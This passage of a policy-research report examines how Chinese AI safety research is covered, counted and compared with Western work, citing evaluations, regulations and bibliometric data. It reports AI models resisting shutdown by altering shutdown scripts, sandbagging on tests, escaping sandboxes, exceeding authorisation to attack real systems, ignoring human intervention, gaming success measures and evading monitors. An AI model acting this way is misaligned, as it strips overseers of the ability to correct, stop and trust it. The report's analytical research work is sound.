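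The figures cannot measure an imbalance, because these essays are famous and the fellow did not count Western readers of comparable Chinese ones. They also concern the general public more than researchers.

CAICT's 2025 governance report, which cites German and American sources, is closer to research and policy. According to ChinAI, its authors include people affiliated with the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so some readers of foreign research are close to government. The report cites the AI Index in a section on unknown risks, including failures of value alignment. A report from Tencent's research institute uses the same international list of language-model weaknesses that CAICT cites. Ding offered these as examples and did not count how many of CAICT's references were foreign.

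## Does Chinese safety research address the same risks?

An editor who knew every Chinese safety paper might still leave most of them out as irrelevant. Overviews such as the Shallow Review mainly cover future AI systems that might cause great harm or escape human control. On this view, it is fair to leave out much Chinese safety research because it addresses other problems, such as hallucination, jailbreaks or politically sensitive content.

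### The case for leaving it out

The best support for this view is Chinese regulation. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. Among other things, they must show that it upholds "core socialist values". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reviews these and later rules and finds that they mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. Sheehan and Singer also see control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules.

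A national standard from spring 2025 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of extremism.

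Colville then tested three chatbots approved for use in China: Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. When asked in English for exchange programmes that help to preserve Uyghur culture, GLM-4.5 and R1 named none and produced only statements about the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Qwen3 named some, but added praise for government work in the region. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, GLM-4.5 denied that any such process exists.

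Colville concluded that China's first priority in AI safety is political control, and that important parts of its approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The article is partly a reply to Sheehan, who had argued that Chinese policy was beginning to take up international concerns about extreme risks.

The chatbot evidence is thin, since Colville describes answers to only two questions and doesn't compare them with answers from Western models. But the answers are what one would expect from the standard, and they show why an editor might be wary. A method that makes a model reliably avoid the subject of Taiwan could appear in a paper on "safety alignment" without helping to prevent a catastrophe. However, Colville notes that some writers on catastrophic AI risk include authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion. By that definition, research on political filtering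 would be relevant, though as evidence of a danger rather than a defence against it.

The word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes it harder to separate such papers from the rest. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes one 2024 document in which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, addressed both. TC260 told companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also listed content that harms the nation's image as a security risk, and told companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. An editor who knows only that an institute works on AI *anquan* can't tell which kind of risk it studies.

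Chinese terms for extreme risks were also unsettled. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI.

All of this evidence is about rules, products and vocabulary, but the overviews list research. Nobody appears to have counted how many Chinese safety papers deal with political content and how many with loss of control. Concordia AI's dataset can't be used to compare the two, because Concordia set out to collect only papers on frontier safety.

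### Loss of control in the official framework

Even official documents fit the view only in part. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a voluntary catalogue of risks and countermeasures. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the framework's treatment of loss of control developed. In the first version, from September 2024, the drafters could not rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, replicating itself and competing with humans for control. The China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) noted this at the time. In version 2.0, a year later, the drafters added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

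Version 2.0 also calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" that can stop a system in extreme situations. It recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, to help prevent terrorists from using AI to obtain this knowledge. Sheehan and Singer quote these passages but point out that the framework covers many other risks, and that the Communist Party's priorities among them are unclear.

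TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses reports of models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Other models in these reports deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and some broke out of isolated test environments and into real systems. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got round the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026, according to The Straits Times.

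The preface to version 3.0 also discusses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and whether progress might outrun human control. Yet the chapter that describes deception and refusal to shut down also includes hallucination, illegal output, leaks of personal data, and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies, because *anquan* covers all of these risks.

Readers can easily find support for opposite conclusions in a list this broad. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety institute MIRI, quotes the passages on self-improvement and deception but not those on illegal content. MIRI was collecting signs that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo shows that Chinese officials have expressed these concerns but not how highly they rank them.

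The framework's practical effect is uncertain because it is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that regulators may still use version 3.0 as a benchmark. TC260 released a draft plan for technical standards within four months of the first version. Some of those standards were in force by October 2025, but the ones Sheehan and Singer mention dealt with labels for AI-generated content, which partly supports the sceptics.

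Some state-backed testing now covers risks closer to loss of control. Hu Naying, a deputy director at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that the danger now includes AI agents that exceed their authority as well as harmful content. When CAICT tried to reproduce such behaviour, some frontier models went beyond their authorisation under certain test conditions and attacked real systems. Hu cautioned that such incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control. The article gives no model names or failure rates, so an overview could report that CAICT ran the tests but little about the results.

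### Two evaluations of frontier risks

Published research is better evidence of relevance than policy documents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025) reports tests of 18 models, eight from Alibaba and DeepSeek and ten from Western companies. It covers seven areas of risk, none of which is political content.

For each area, the lab tried to define a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or release. None of the models crossed a red line.

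| Risk area | What Shanghai AI Lab found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models in the green zone |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models in the green zone |
| Self-replication | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone |
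| Biological and chemical risks | Could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

Several of these tests address the central worries about future systems. The lab tested for self-replication by examining whether an agent could copy its own weights and software to another machine and run there without human supervision. One test for deception looked for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation to hide what it can do. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results do not describe current ones. Even among the models tested, newer ones tended to score worse on safety for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

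Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the findings resembled those of Western researchers. A similar result from a separate group makes the Western findings more credible, so the study is worth including even if it adds little that is new. An overview of who works on what should also include both groups. The agreement may be partly due to shared methods, because the lab's testing tools included Inspect, software from the British government's AI safety institute.

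The lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five of the areas and uses harder cyberattack scenarios. It also tests whether models can persuade one another and examines how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. The lab also tested ways to reduce the risks.

The other large evaluation, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It divides AI safety into 20 areas and 94 narrower risks, and tests 22 models from American and Chinese companies. The areas range from hate speech and privacy to robots, scientific research, and catastrophic risks such as loss of control. None of the 20 areas is devoted to political content, though the questions about illegal use include some on national security. The team works mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two related Beijing institutes.

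Nearly all the models did well on familiar harms and much worse on the newer risks. When acting as agents, some kept pursuing their goals and ignored commands from humans trying to intervene. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had longer to train models against familiar harms, often by teaching them to avoid certain words rather than to recognise dangerous intentions.

They also repeated the tests with five kinds of jailbreak. Meta's Llama models had seemed safe when asked directly about familiar harms, but the attacks raised their failure rates at least several times over. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the attacks well. Claude models did best in the overall ranking of 18 models, and DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT models were level with them or close behind. However, a version of DeepSeek's V3.2 optimised for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version.

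An overall ranking depends on how each area is weighted, and a test of power-seeking is only indirect evidence of what a system would do in real use. These problems are common in benchmarks everywhere and do not make the research irrelevant to loss of control.

Other Chinese researchers work on related questions. The newsletter AI Safety in China has covered papers on the risk that agents replicate themselves, on removing harmful data from models, and on defences against people who retrain a model for malicious purposes. Zhang Jing (2026) reported in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* that Ma Xingjun's team at Fudan University studies how to make recursive self-improvement safe. Ma found that AI systems sometimes changed the measure of success instead of completing the task, and thinks that methods designed for content safety work poorly for agents.

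Yet Ma regards AI as essentially a tool and considers talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerated. An editor who judged relevance by an author's general outlook could miss this research, although its subject is clearly AI safety.

### Applying the same standard to both countries

An editor can reasonably exclude research on jailbreaks, but only if the rule also applies to Western papers. Western overviews include a good deal of this work. The Shallow Review lists attacks on current models, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on robustness. If an overview lists an American paper on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) but omits a comparable Chinese one, relevance can't explain the omission.

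Broader descriptions of the field also include evaluations of current models. The first research area in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is risk assessment, which includes evaluations of AI systems and a separate section on loss of control. Both of the large Chinese evaluations would fit in this area.

The same standard will also exclude some Chinese work. The Shallow Review's stated scope is technical research to prevent large unintended harm from future AI systems. That definition gives a different result for each of three Chinese examples.

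The first is a framework from Tsinghua University for predicting when an AI system will behave in ways its operators can't control. *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026), a July article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes the framework. It begins with an incident in which OpenAI's models had no internet access during a cybersecurity test and exploited a software flaw as they looked for the answers. Predicting such behaviour is technical work on unintended harm, so the framework clearly fits the definition. The framework appeared too late for the review's 2025 edition, but a later edition could include it.

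*面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case. It divides the risks of language models into those that arise inside the model and those that come from its use. It uses AI and human experts together to record real incidents on standard "risk label cards", then rates each type of risk as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring method from computer security. The method is partly technical, but it is meant to guide governance, and the incidents involve existing models. A strict reading of the definition would exclude the paper, but an editor who already lists evaluations of current models might include it.

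Wasil and Durgin record that Fang Binxing, one of the paper's authors, warned in 2020 of AI systems that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". But a paper need not address all its authors' concerns, so their views would not settle the question. The paper would suit the AI Risk Repository, but the repository's language rule excludes the Chinese text. One overview could therefore omit the paper because of its relevance, and another because of its language.

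*从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), by Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Communist Party's Central Party School, is about how law could prevent an AI accident comparable to Chernobyl. It proposes rules on transparency, safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Its subject is as serious as any in the Shallow Review, but it falls outside the definition because it contains legal and policy analysis instead of technical research. An American law article on the same subject would be excluded for the same reason.

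| Chinese work | Technical research? | Large unintended harm from future systems? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's prediction framework | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| Jia Kun and colleagues' risk classification | Partly | Partly | Borderline |
| Weng's legal proposals | No | Yes | Outside |

These three examples show that "Chinese safety research" is too broad a category to accept or reject as a whole. Because they were hand-picked, they can't show what proportion of Chinese research would pass.

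### Companies and academic researchers

People often apply criticism of Chinese companies to Chinese researchers in general. Colville tested company chatbots, and the Shallow Review's entry on China is mostly about companies. Neither is good evidence about what universities and public laboratories study.

DeepSeek's own publications do not cover all the safety testing of its models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. Shanghai AI Lab published results on both subjects for two DeepSeek models, and Tong and colleagues published a safety ranking that includes DeepSeek.

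Company promises are also a poor guide to academic research. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged to assess their models for safety before release, and another five signed an updated version in July 2025. Ten of the original 17 also contributed to the national standard that puts socialist values first, so Colville reads the pledge as putting political security first. That may be right about the companies, but an editor cannot infer from it what a laboratory at Fudan is working on.

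Even a single company can work in both areas. Zhipu, whose chatbot avoided the question about Uyghur culture, now calls itself Z.AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has eight contributors, three from Z.AI and five from Concordia AI, and deals with risks from models whose weights anyone can download. A framework does not show how safe Z.AI's own models are, and outsiders could not judge that unless the company published test results.

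## How do the gaps affect comparisons between countries?

A ranking of countries by their safety research leaves out any papers missing from the collection it is based on. The most complete such ranking is in the Research Almanac, an online dashboard from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). It shows the United States well ahead of China, but it counts only research in English.

### How the Research Almanac counts papers

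ETO begins with its Merged Academic Corpus, which holds hundreds of millions of article records from many datasets. A classifier selects the articles on AI safety, using what ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls "a very broad definition" that extends to security and related concerns. Prominent topics in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from. Because the definition covers security, a paper whose author translates *anquan* as "security" is more likely to be included here than in a search for words beginning with "safe". The classifier also selects some irrelevant articles, so ETO treats its totals as estimates.

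ETO drops every article that has neither an English title nor an English abstract. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus contains relatively little Chinese-language publication data because Chinese policies have made it hard to get.

Finally, ETO assigns articles to countries by the authors' institutions. If the record gives no institution, the article stays in the world total but may count for no country. ETO gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

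| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of all AI safety articles | 21% | 12% |
| Growth, 2019 to 2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Highly cited articles | 1,643 | 916 |
| Share of highly cited articles | 30% | 16% |

The United States has about 1.8 times as many articles as China, both overall and among "highly cited" articles, which are the 10% with the most citations of those published in the same year. The American lead is 14 percentage points among highly cited articles and 9 among all articles because both countries have larger shares of the highly cited ones. About 14% of each country's articles are highly cited, so this measure gives no evidence that the typical American article has more influence than the typical Chinese one.

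Citations per article favour the United States more clearly, partly because Chinese output has grown faster, so its articles are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. The highly cited group doesn't have this problem because its articles are compared only with others from the same year. Home bias, the tendency to cite work from one's own country, still affects both measures, since American researchers write many of the citing papers.

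Tsinghua University has 145 highly cited articles, more than any other organisation, and Carnegie Mellon University is second with 126. But Carnegie Mellon's highly cited articles average 366 citations each, compared with 163 for Tsinghua's.

### Why the American share fell

ETO has published country shares for three overlapping periods. The total for the latest period is an estimate from the country counts and shares.

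| Period | Articles | US share | China share | US share, highly cited | China share, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,400 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The American share has almost halved in two updates. The drop could be real, because a country's share falls when other countries' output grows faster. India's output, for example, grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024.

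But the number of American articles also fell, from about 13,500 in the middle release (30% of 45,000) to 11,829 in the latest, and growth elsewhere cannot explain that. The latest release dropped 2018 and added 2024, which should have raised the count because American output was growing. At least part of the latest fall must therefore come from a change in ETO's data or methods.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes two such changes: more accurate data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. The affiliation data are the more likely cause, because the total number of safety articles rose while the American number fell. ETO does not say how much either change affected the safety figures.

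The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, could more easily reflect real growth elsewhere, since the number of American articles rose from about 12,000 to 13,500. Even so, the three releases do not show a reliable trend. The growth rates in the latest release are better evidence, because ETO calculated every year's figure from the same version of its data.

### How many missing articles would change the ranking?

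Nobody appears to have counted the AI safety articles that exist only in Chinese, but we can calculate how many there would have to be to change the result. If the Almanac leaves out *x* of them, China's share of the enlarged total is:

share = (6,772 + *x*) ÷ (56,400 + *x*)

| Missing Chinese-only articles | Their share of China's output | China's world share | US world share |
|---|---|---|---|
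| 0 | 0% | 12% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| 5,057 | 43% | 19% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 25% | 18% |

Adding about 2,000 missing articles would raise China's share from 12% to 15%. China would need 5,057 additional articles to match the United States, and these would make up 43% of its new total.

Research on clinical trials suggests two very different estimates of how many Chinese articles could be missing. Of the 470 registered drug trials that Jia and colleagues traced, 22% appeared only in Chinese. The same proportion in AI safety would mean about 1,900 missing articles and leave the United States comfortably ahead. But their unpublished estimate for all clinical trials had more than forty in Chinese for every one in English, and a similar ratio in AI safety would put China far ahead. AI safety is probably nearer to the first case, since machine learning researchers have strong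 reasons to publish in English and the Almanac already includes some Chinese-language articles that have English abstracts.

The American lead is less secure in 2024, the most recent year, than in the six-year total, which includes early years when China published much less. If each country's output grew by a constant percentage, the United States published about 2,500 articles in 2024 and China about 2,100. Roughly 400 missing Chinese articles, or 15% of China's output with those articles included, would close that gap. If output instead grew by the same number of articles each year, it would take about 600, or 25%. The proportion from the drug trials falls between 15% and 25%, so it is unclear from the Almanac which country published more in 2024 across all languages.

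China's faster growth is harder to attribute to gaps in coverage. Some of it could come from researchers switching from Chinese to English publication, which would raise the Almanac's count without any increase in research. But even if half of China's 2019 articles were only in Chinese and none were in 2024, its total output would still have grown by about 130%, twice the American rate. The two countries' growth rates would be equal only if nearly two-thirds of China's 2019 articles were only in Chinese and none were in 2024.

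Adding Chinese-language work also could not move China below second place, because it could only increase China's lead over Germany, which is third with 2,588 articles.

ETO has also found that China is less prominent in safety than in AI research as a whole. China accounted for 25% of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and the United States for 18%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The total was about 1.2 million articles, so safety made up roughly 1.2% of China's output and 5.6% of America's. The older affiliation data may have inflated the American figure, but even half that figure would be more than twice China's.

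The English-only rule is unlikely to explain this difference, because it applies to every subject. In the latest data on autonomy, a field that includes self-driving cars, China has 19% of the articles and the United States 18%. To explain the difference, the rule would have to exclude a much larger share of China's safety research than of its other AI research. That could happen if Chinese safety work is unusually tied to domestic rules and standards, but nobody has shown that it does.

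These results all depend on ETO's broad definition of AI safety. A country could lead in research on fairness and data poisoning while doing little on loss of control, and the Almanac would not separate the two. Concordia AI's monthly counts use a narrower definition but cover only China, so they cannot be used to rank countries either.

### Counting company disclosures instead

In October 2026 many readers saw a much less favourable figure for China, SemiAnalysis's finding that only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases (3.6%) had published safety results. SemiAnalysis measured what companies disclose about their products, which is different from writing research papers.

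The sample covered nine companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that SemiAnalysis accepted a safety result only if it was a specific published finding about a particular version of a model, on a subject such as harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. Nine releases had a result by launch, and another 16 received one afterwards, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349.

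Of the nine documents available at launch, only four described how safely the model behaved, and only three covered its ability to contribute to cyberattacks or biological risks. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, 93% of releases had no published results.

Reuters reported the count on 9 October, and China Economic Review summarised the report three days later. Neither that summary nor SecurityLab's article states which languages SemiAnalysis used in its search. If its researchers searched mainly in English, they could have missed results on Chinese websites or in WeChat posts. But they would have to have missed very many results to reverse the finding. If they had missed as many as they found, the figure would be 7.2%. They would have to have missed about 400 for half of the releases to have results.

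Counting releases creates a larger uncertainty. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many were presumably variants of the same model. A company that tested the largest of ten versions and published the result would have a disclosure rate of 10%, even if the other nine were less capable copies. Counting companies gives a much higher figure. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, five out of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be correct if those five publish results for only a few of their models.

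A count of company disclosures also leaves out much of the testing by other organisations. CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models, as ChinAI notes, so readers can't match those results to specific releases. This testing may make the models safer, but customers can't use it to find out which ones performed badly.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figure cannot show whether American companies do better. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies across the two countries and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks involving their products or customers. This kind of disclosure is narrower than safety testing, and a company could publish extensive test results but still not be counted if it never reported how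 criminals were using its model.

The same Chinese companies can appear to publish a lot on safety by one measure and almost nothing by another. ETO, which defines safety broadly, counts 162 safety articles from Tencent, 125 from Alibaba and 76 from Baidu, compared with 124 from Meta. All three Chinese companies are also in SemiAnalysis's sample, in which most models were released without a published safety result.

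### How the figures enter policy arguments

At least one headline turned the disclosure figure into a broader claim. China Economic Review's headline stays close to the data, saying that Chinese firms publish test results for only 3.6% of models. SecurityLab's headline, in translation, says that China threw out its safety rules to defeat Silicon Valley. The count cannot support that claim about national policy, and the article names no rule that China abandoned. Anyone who read only the headline would also miss the article's caution that companies may have run tests without publishing them.

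In the United States, such claims usually appear in arguments about domestic rules. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, calls the typical objection "but China". When someone proposes a safety requirement for American companies, someone else replies that China does not care about AI safety and will never slow down, so any American restraint would help Beijing. In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on the show with Concordia's chief executive, Labenz recalled policy discussions at a conference in Berkeley that rested on assumptions about China. Some participants were technical staff at leading AI developers.

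The objection has more force when the American lead in capabilities is short. In June 2026, a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, appeared to match the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The Trump administration was still debating how to release two stronger Anthropic models, given concerns about safety and national security. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months. If he was right, a safety review lasting several months could use up much of that lead.

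That argument depends on how fast Chinese companies are advancing and whether they would also slow down. A count of safety papers or disclosures is only indirect evidence on either point, since a company might delay a dangerous model without publishing anything or release one despite publishing a long report. Some American rules would also be worthwhile whatever China did. For example, testing whether an American model helps people make biological weapons reduces the risk from that model even if no Chinese company runs a similar test.

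People who reject the "but China" claim have cited research and regulation as evidence. An opinion article in Time, summarised by the Longterm Wiki, argues that the United States should develop its own strong regulatory framework instead of using China as a reason for inaction. The article describes Chinese regulation of content, data security and social harms as a model worth studying.

Labenz makes a more detailed case in his episode, recorded after a two-week visit to China in July 2026. He uses Concordia's counts to show that Chinese research has grown more than tenfold since 2023, to 50 or 60 papers a month. He estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries together produce between 50 and a few hundred. That range is too wide for a ranking, since the English-speaking countries could be producing about as much as China or several times more. The figures are enough,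 however, to refute the claim that China does almost no safety research.

He also attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University. Speakers there named safety centres in Berkeley and London as models, and the research presented drew on work by Western groups such as Apollo Research and METR. The podcast's staff searched for English-language coverage of the launch and found none. People who follow the field only in English would probably not have heard about it, which makes it easier to keep believing that China is uninterested in AI safety.

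Labenz says that the Chinese government kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. This is a counterexample to the claim that China would never slow its own industry. But the rules that followed dealt mainly with harmful content and security, so the episode does not show that officials would accept a similar delay to prevent a catastrophe.

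Labenz also concedes that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the national difference, and that without them American companies would look much more like Chinese ones. He supports this with a Concordia website that scores 47 models from several countries and with tests by the research group FAR.AI. The FAR.AI results only partly fit his view. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but Chinese models were easier still. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, which is a reason to rely more on the published scores than on his summary of them.

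### Why paper counts don't show safe practice

Refuting the "but China" claim with evidence of growing research does not prove that Chinese AI is safe. Research can make models safer only if developers use it, and the university groups that make up most of Concordia's list do not decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model.

Several Chinese companies also signed international commitments in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks but have not done so, which Labenz regards as a real shortcoming. His best guess is that companies and officials in China see setting standards as the government's job. Even if he is right, the government has not set the missing standards. SecurityLab reports that China has no mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models, and that TC260's latest framework sets no binding thresholds for those capabilities. Meanwhile, a state plan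 sets a target of more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

The same caution applies to the United States, which has the most articles in the Almanac. Its larger research output did not prevent weaknesses in companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on these practices, found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

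Tests of models are better evidence of their safety than counts of safety papers. In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But the model could still turn off a program designed to stop it and exploit blind spots in monitoring, and it sometimes obeyed deceptive instructions during long tasks. Publishing these results as a paper would add one to the count of Chinese safety research, whether or not DeepSeek fixed the problems.

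## How can an overview include this work?

A team that wants to cover Chinese research can follow the usual procedure for a systematic review, with a few additions. Medical reviewers have tried most of these, so there is some evidence of how well they work and what resources they require.

### Setting the rules and searching in Chinese

The team should decide what counts as Chinese before it searches, and should record institution and language separately for every item. One column can show whether any author works at an institution in mainland China, with a separate code for Hong Kong. Another can show whether the text exists in Chinese, English or both. TC260's safety framework has an official English translation, for example, so the team would list it once, marked as both. Readers who prefer a different definition can then recount the list.

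Reviewers often promise to accept work in other languages but don't search for it in those languages. In *Language inclusion intentions in scoping reviews*, Wang and Moody (2025) examined 249 published plans for scoping reviews, which map a field broadly. In 121 of the plans, the reviewers would accept at least one language besides English, but only 13 plans mentioned search terms in another language.

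A short list of Chinese terms for AI safety might look like this:

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全 | réngōng zhìnéng ānquán | AI safety or security |
| 大模型安全 | dà móxíng ānquán | safety or security of large models |
| 智能体安全 | zhìnéngtǐ ānquán | safety or security of AI agents |
| 价值对齐 | jiàzhí duìqí | value alignment |
| 失控 | shīkòng | loss of control |
| 安全评测 | ānquán píngcè | safety evaluation |
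| 越狱攻击 | yuèyù gōngjī | jailbreak attack |
| 可解释性 | kě jiěshì xìng | interpretability |

Some of these terms are too broad to use alone. A search for 失控 will also find articles about runaway vehicles, so the team should combine it with the word for AI, 人工智能.

Someone who reads Chinese should also test the list on papers the team already knows. The title of the risk classification by Jia Kun and colleagues contains 大语言模型 (*dà yǔyán móxíng*, large language model) and 风险 (*fēngxiǎn*, risk), but none of the phrases on the list. The team would add that pair and search again.

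The main databases to search are CNKI, Wanfang and VIP. *Current status, challenges and future development of self-service appointment platforms*, a review of hospital booking systems, is a useful model for reporting the results because it gives the number of records found in each database. The reviewers found 865 in CNKI, 742 in Wanfang, 518 in VIP and a total of 3,550 in three international databases. They still thought they had too few Chinese-language studies, and a further targeted search found 13 more records.

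Searching Chinese abstracts with English queries is also becoming practical. *NeuCLIRTech* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) tested search systems on 396,209 abstracts from Chinese journals, using 110 queries in both languages. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well a system placed the most useful papers among its first 20 results. The best system that did not re-sort its results scored 0.480 with Chinese queries and 0.472 with English ones, so the query language made almost no difference. However, these systems could search the whole collection directly, whereas an overview team may only be able to use a database's own search box. The articles also date from 2010 to 2020, before most research on the safety of large language models.

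### Newsletters and other starting points

Concordia AI's dataset and list of key groups can supply the first papers and laboratories to check. The team will need newsletters to find documents outside journals.

Concordia's newsletter covers official tests and standards well. For example, *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Most of the issue is about policy, and it mentions only a few research papers.

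The China AI Bulletin is a fortnightly newsletter from an American non-profit. According to Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, it covers Chinese papers on alignment, robustness and evaluations as well as company releases and regulation. Jeff Ding's ChinAI provides longer translations, but of far fewer documents.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout, a free service that summarises articles from a dozen Chinese outlets, along with others its analysts find in their own reading. The outlets include CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. A language model drafts the summaries, and two editors check them. Scout is still active, and ETO published its thirtieth selection of editors' picks in September 2026. A team can use Scout to find documents, but the editors choose articles by their own judgement, and ETO advises against using the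 service for quantitative analysis. If Scout has little on a subject, a team can't conclude that the subject is rare in China.

Volunteers also compile English reading lists on China and AI. These help newcomers learn which institutions matter, but they tend to focus on policy and go out of date quickly.

The team can follow citations from these starting papers to find further work. Some of the starting papers should come from Chinese institutions, because American papers seldom lead to Chinese ones.

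### Screening with machine translation

Machine translation used to be a serious weakness. In *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports* (2013), Balk, Chung and colleagues asked researchers to extract facts from medical articles that Google had translated from five languages. Chinese gave the worst results. According to *Should we search Chinese biomedical databases when performing systematic reviews?*, about one item in five was extracted incorrectly more than half the time.

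Newer systems do much better. For *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to translate scientific papers from English into 28 languages. The model then answered multiple-choice questions using only the translations, and got 95.9% right on average, compared with 97.3% for the English originals. The same model wrote the questions, translated the papers and took the test, so the test may have missed some of its mistakes. Fifteen scientists also reviewed translations of their own papers. Nearly all thought the translations conveyed the information with few or no problems, but most disliked the style or the handling of technical terms. An overview would instead need translation from Chinese into English, where a word like *anquan* can still be hard to translate.

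Medical reviewers already combine machine translation with human checks. In *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, the reviewers screened translated abstracts and used Google Translate for parts of the Chinese papers. A Chinese-speaking colleague checked a random 10% of the data from those papers and found no serious errors. This check covered only studies the reviewers had kept, and they acknowledge that a bad translation could have led them to discard a relevant study earlier.

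Language models can also screen abstracts for relevance, but tests of how well they do this disagree widely. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested eight models from 2026 on papers that human reviewers had already sorted. Two tests in medicine, *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* and *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, found much better results with older models.

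| Test | Material | Relevant papers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Huotala and colleagues | 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews | 59% on average; 52% to 67% depending on the model |
| *High-performance automated abstract screening* | 119,695 search results from 23 medical reviews | 0% to 24% for the best combinations of model and prompt |
| *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection* | Five medical reviews | 0% to 10% for two models, 11% to 23% for a third |

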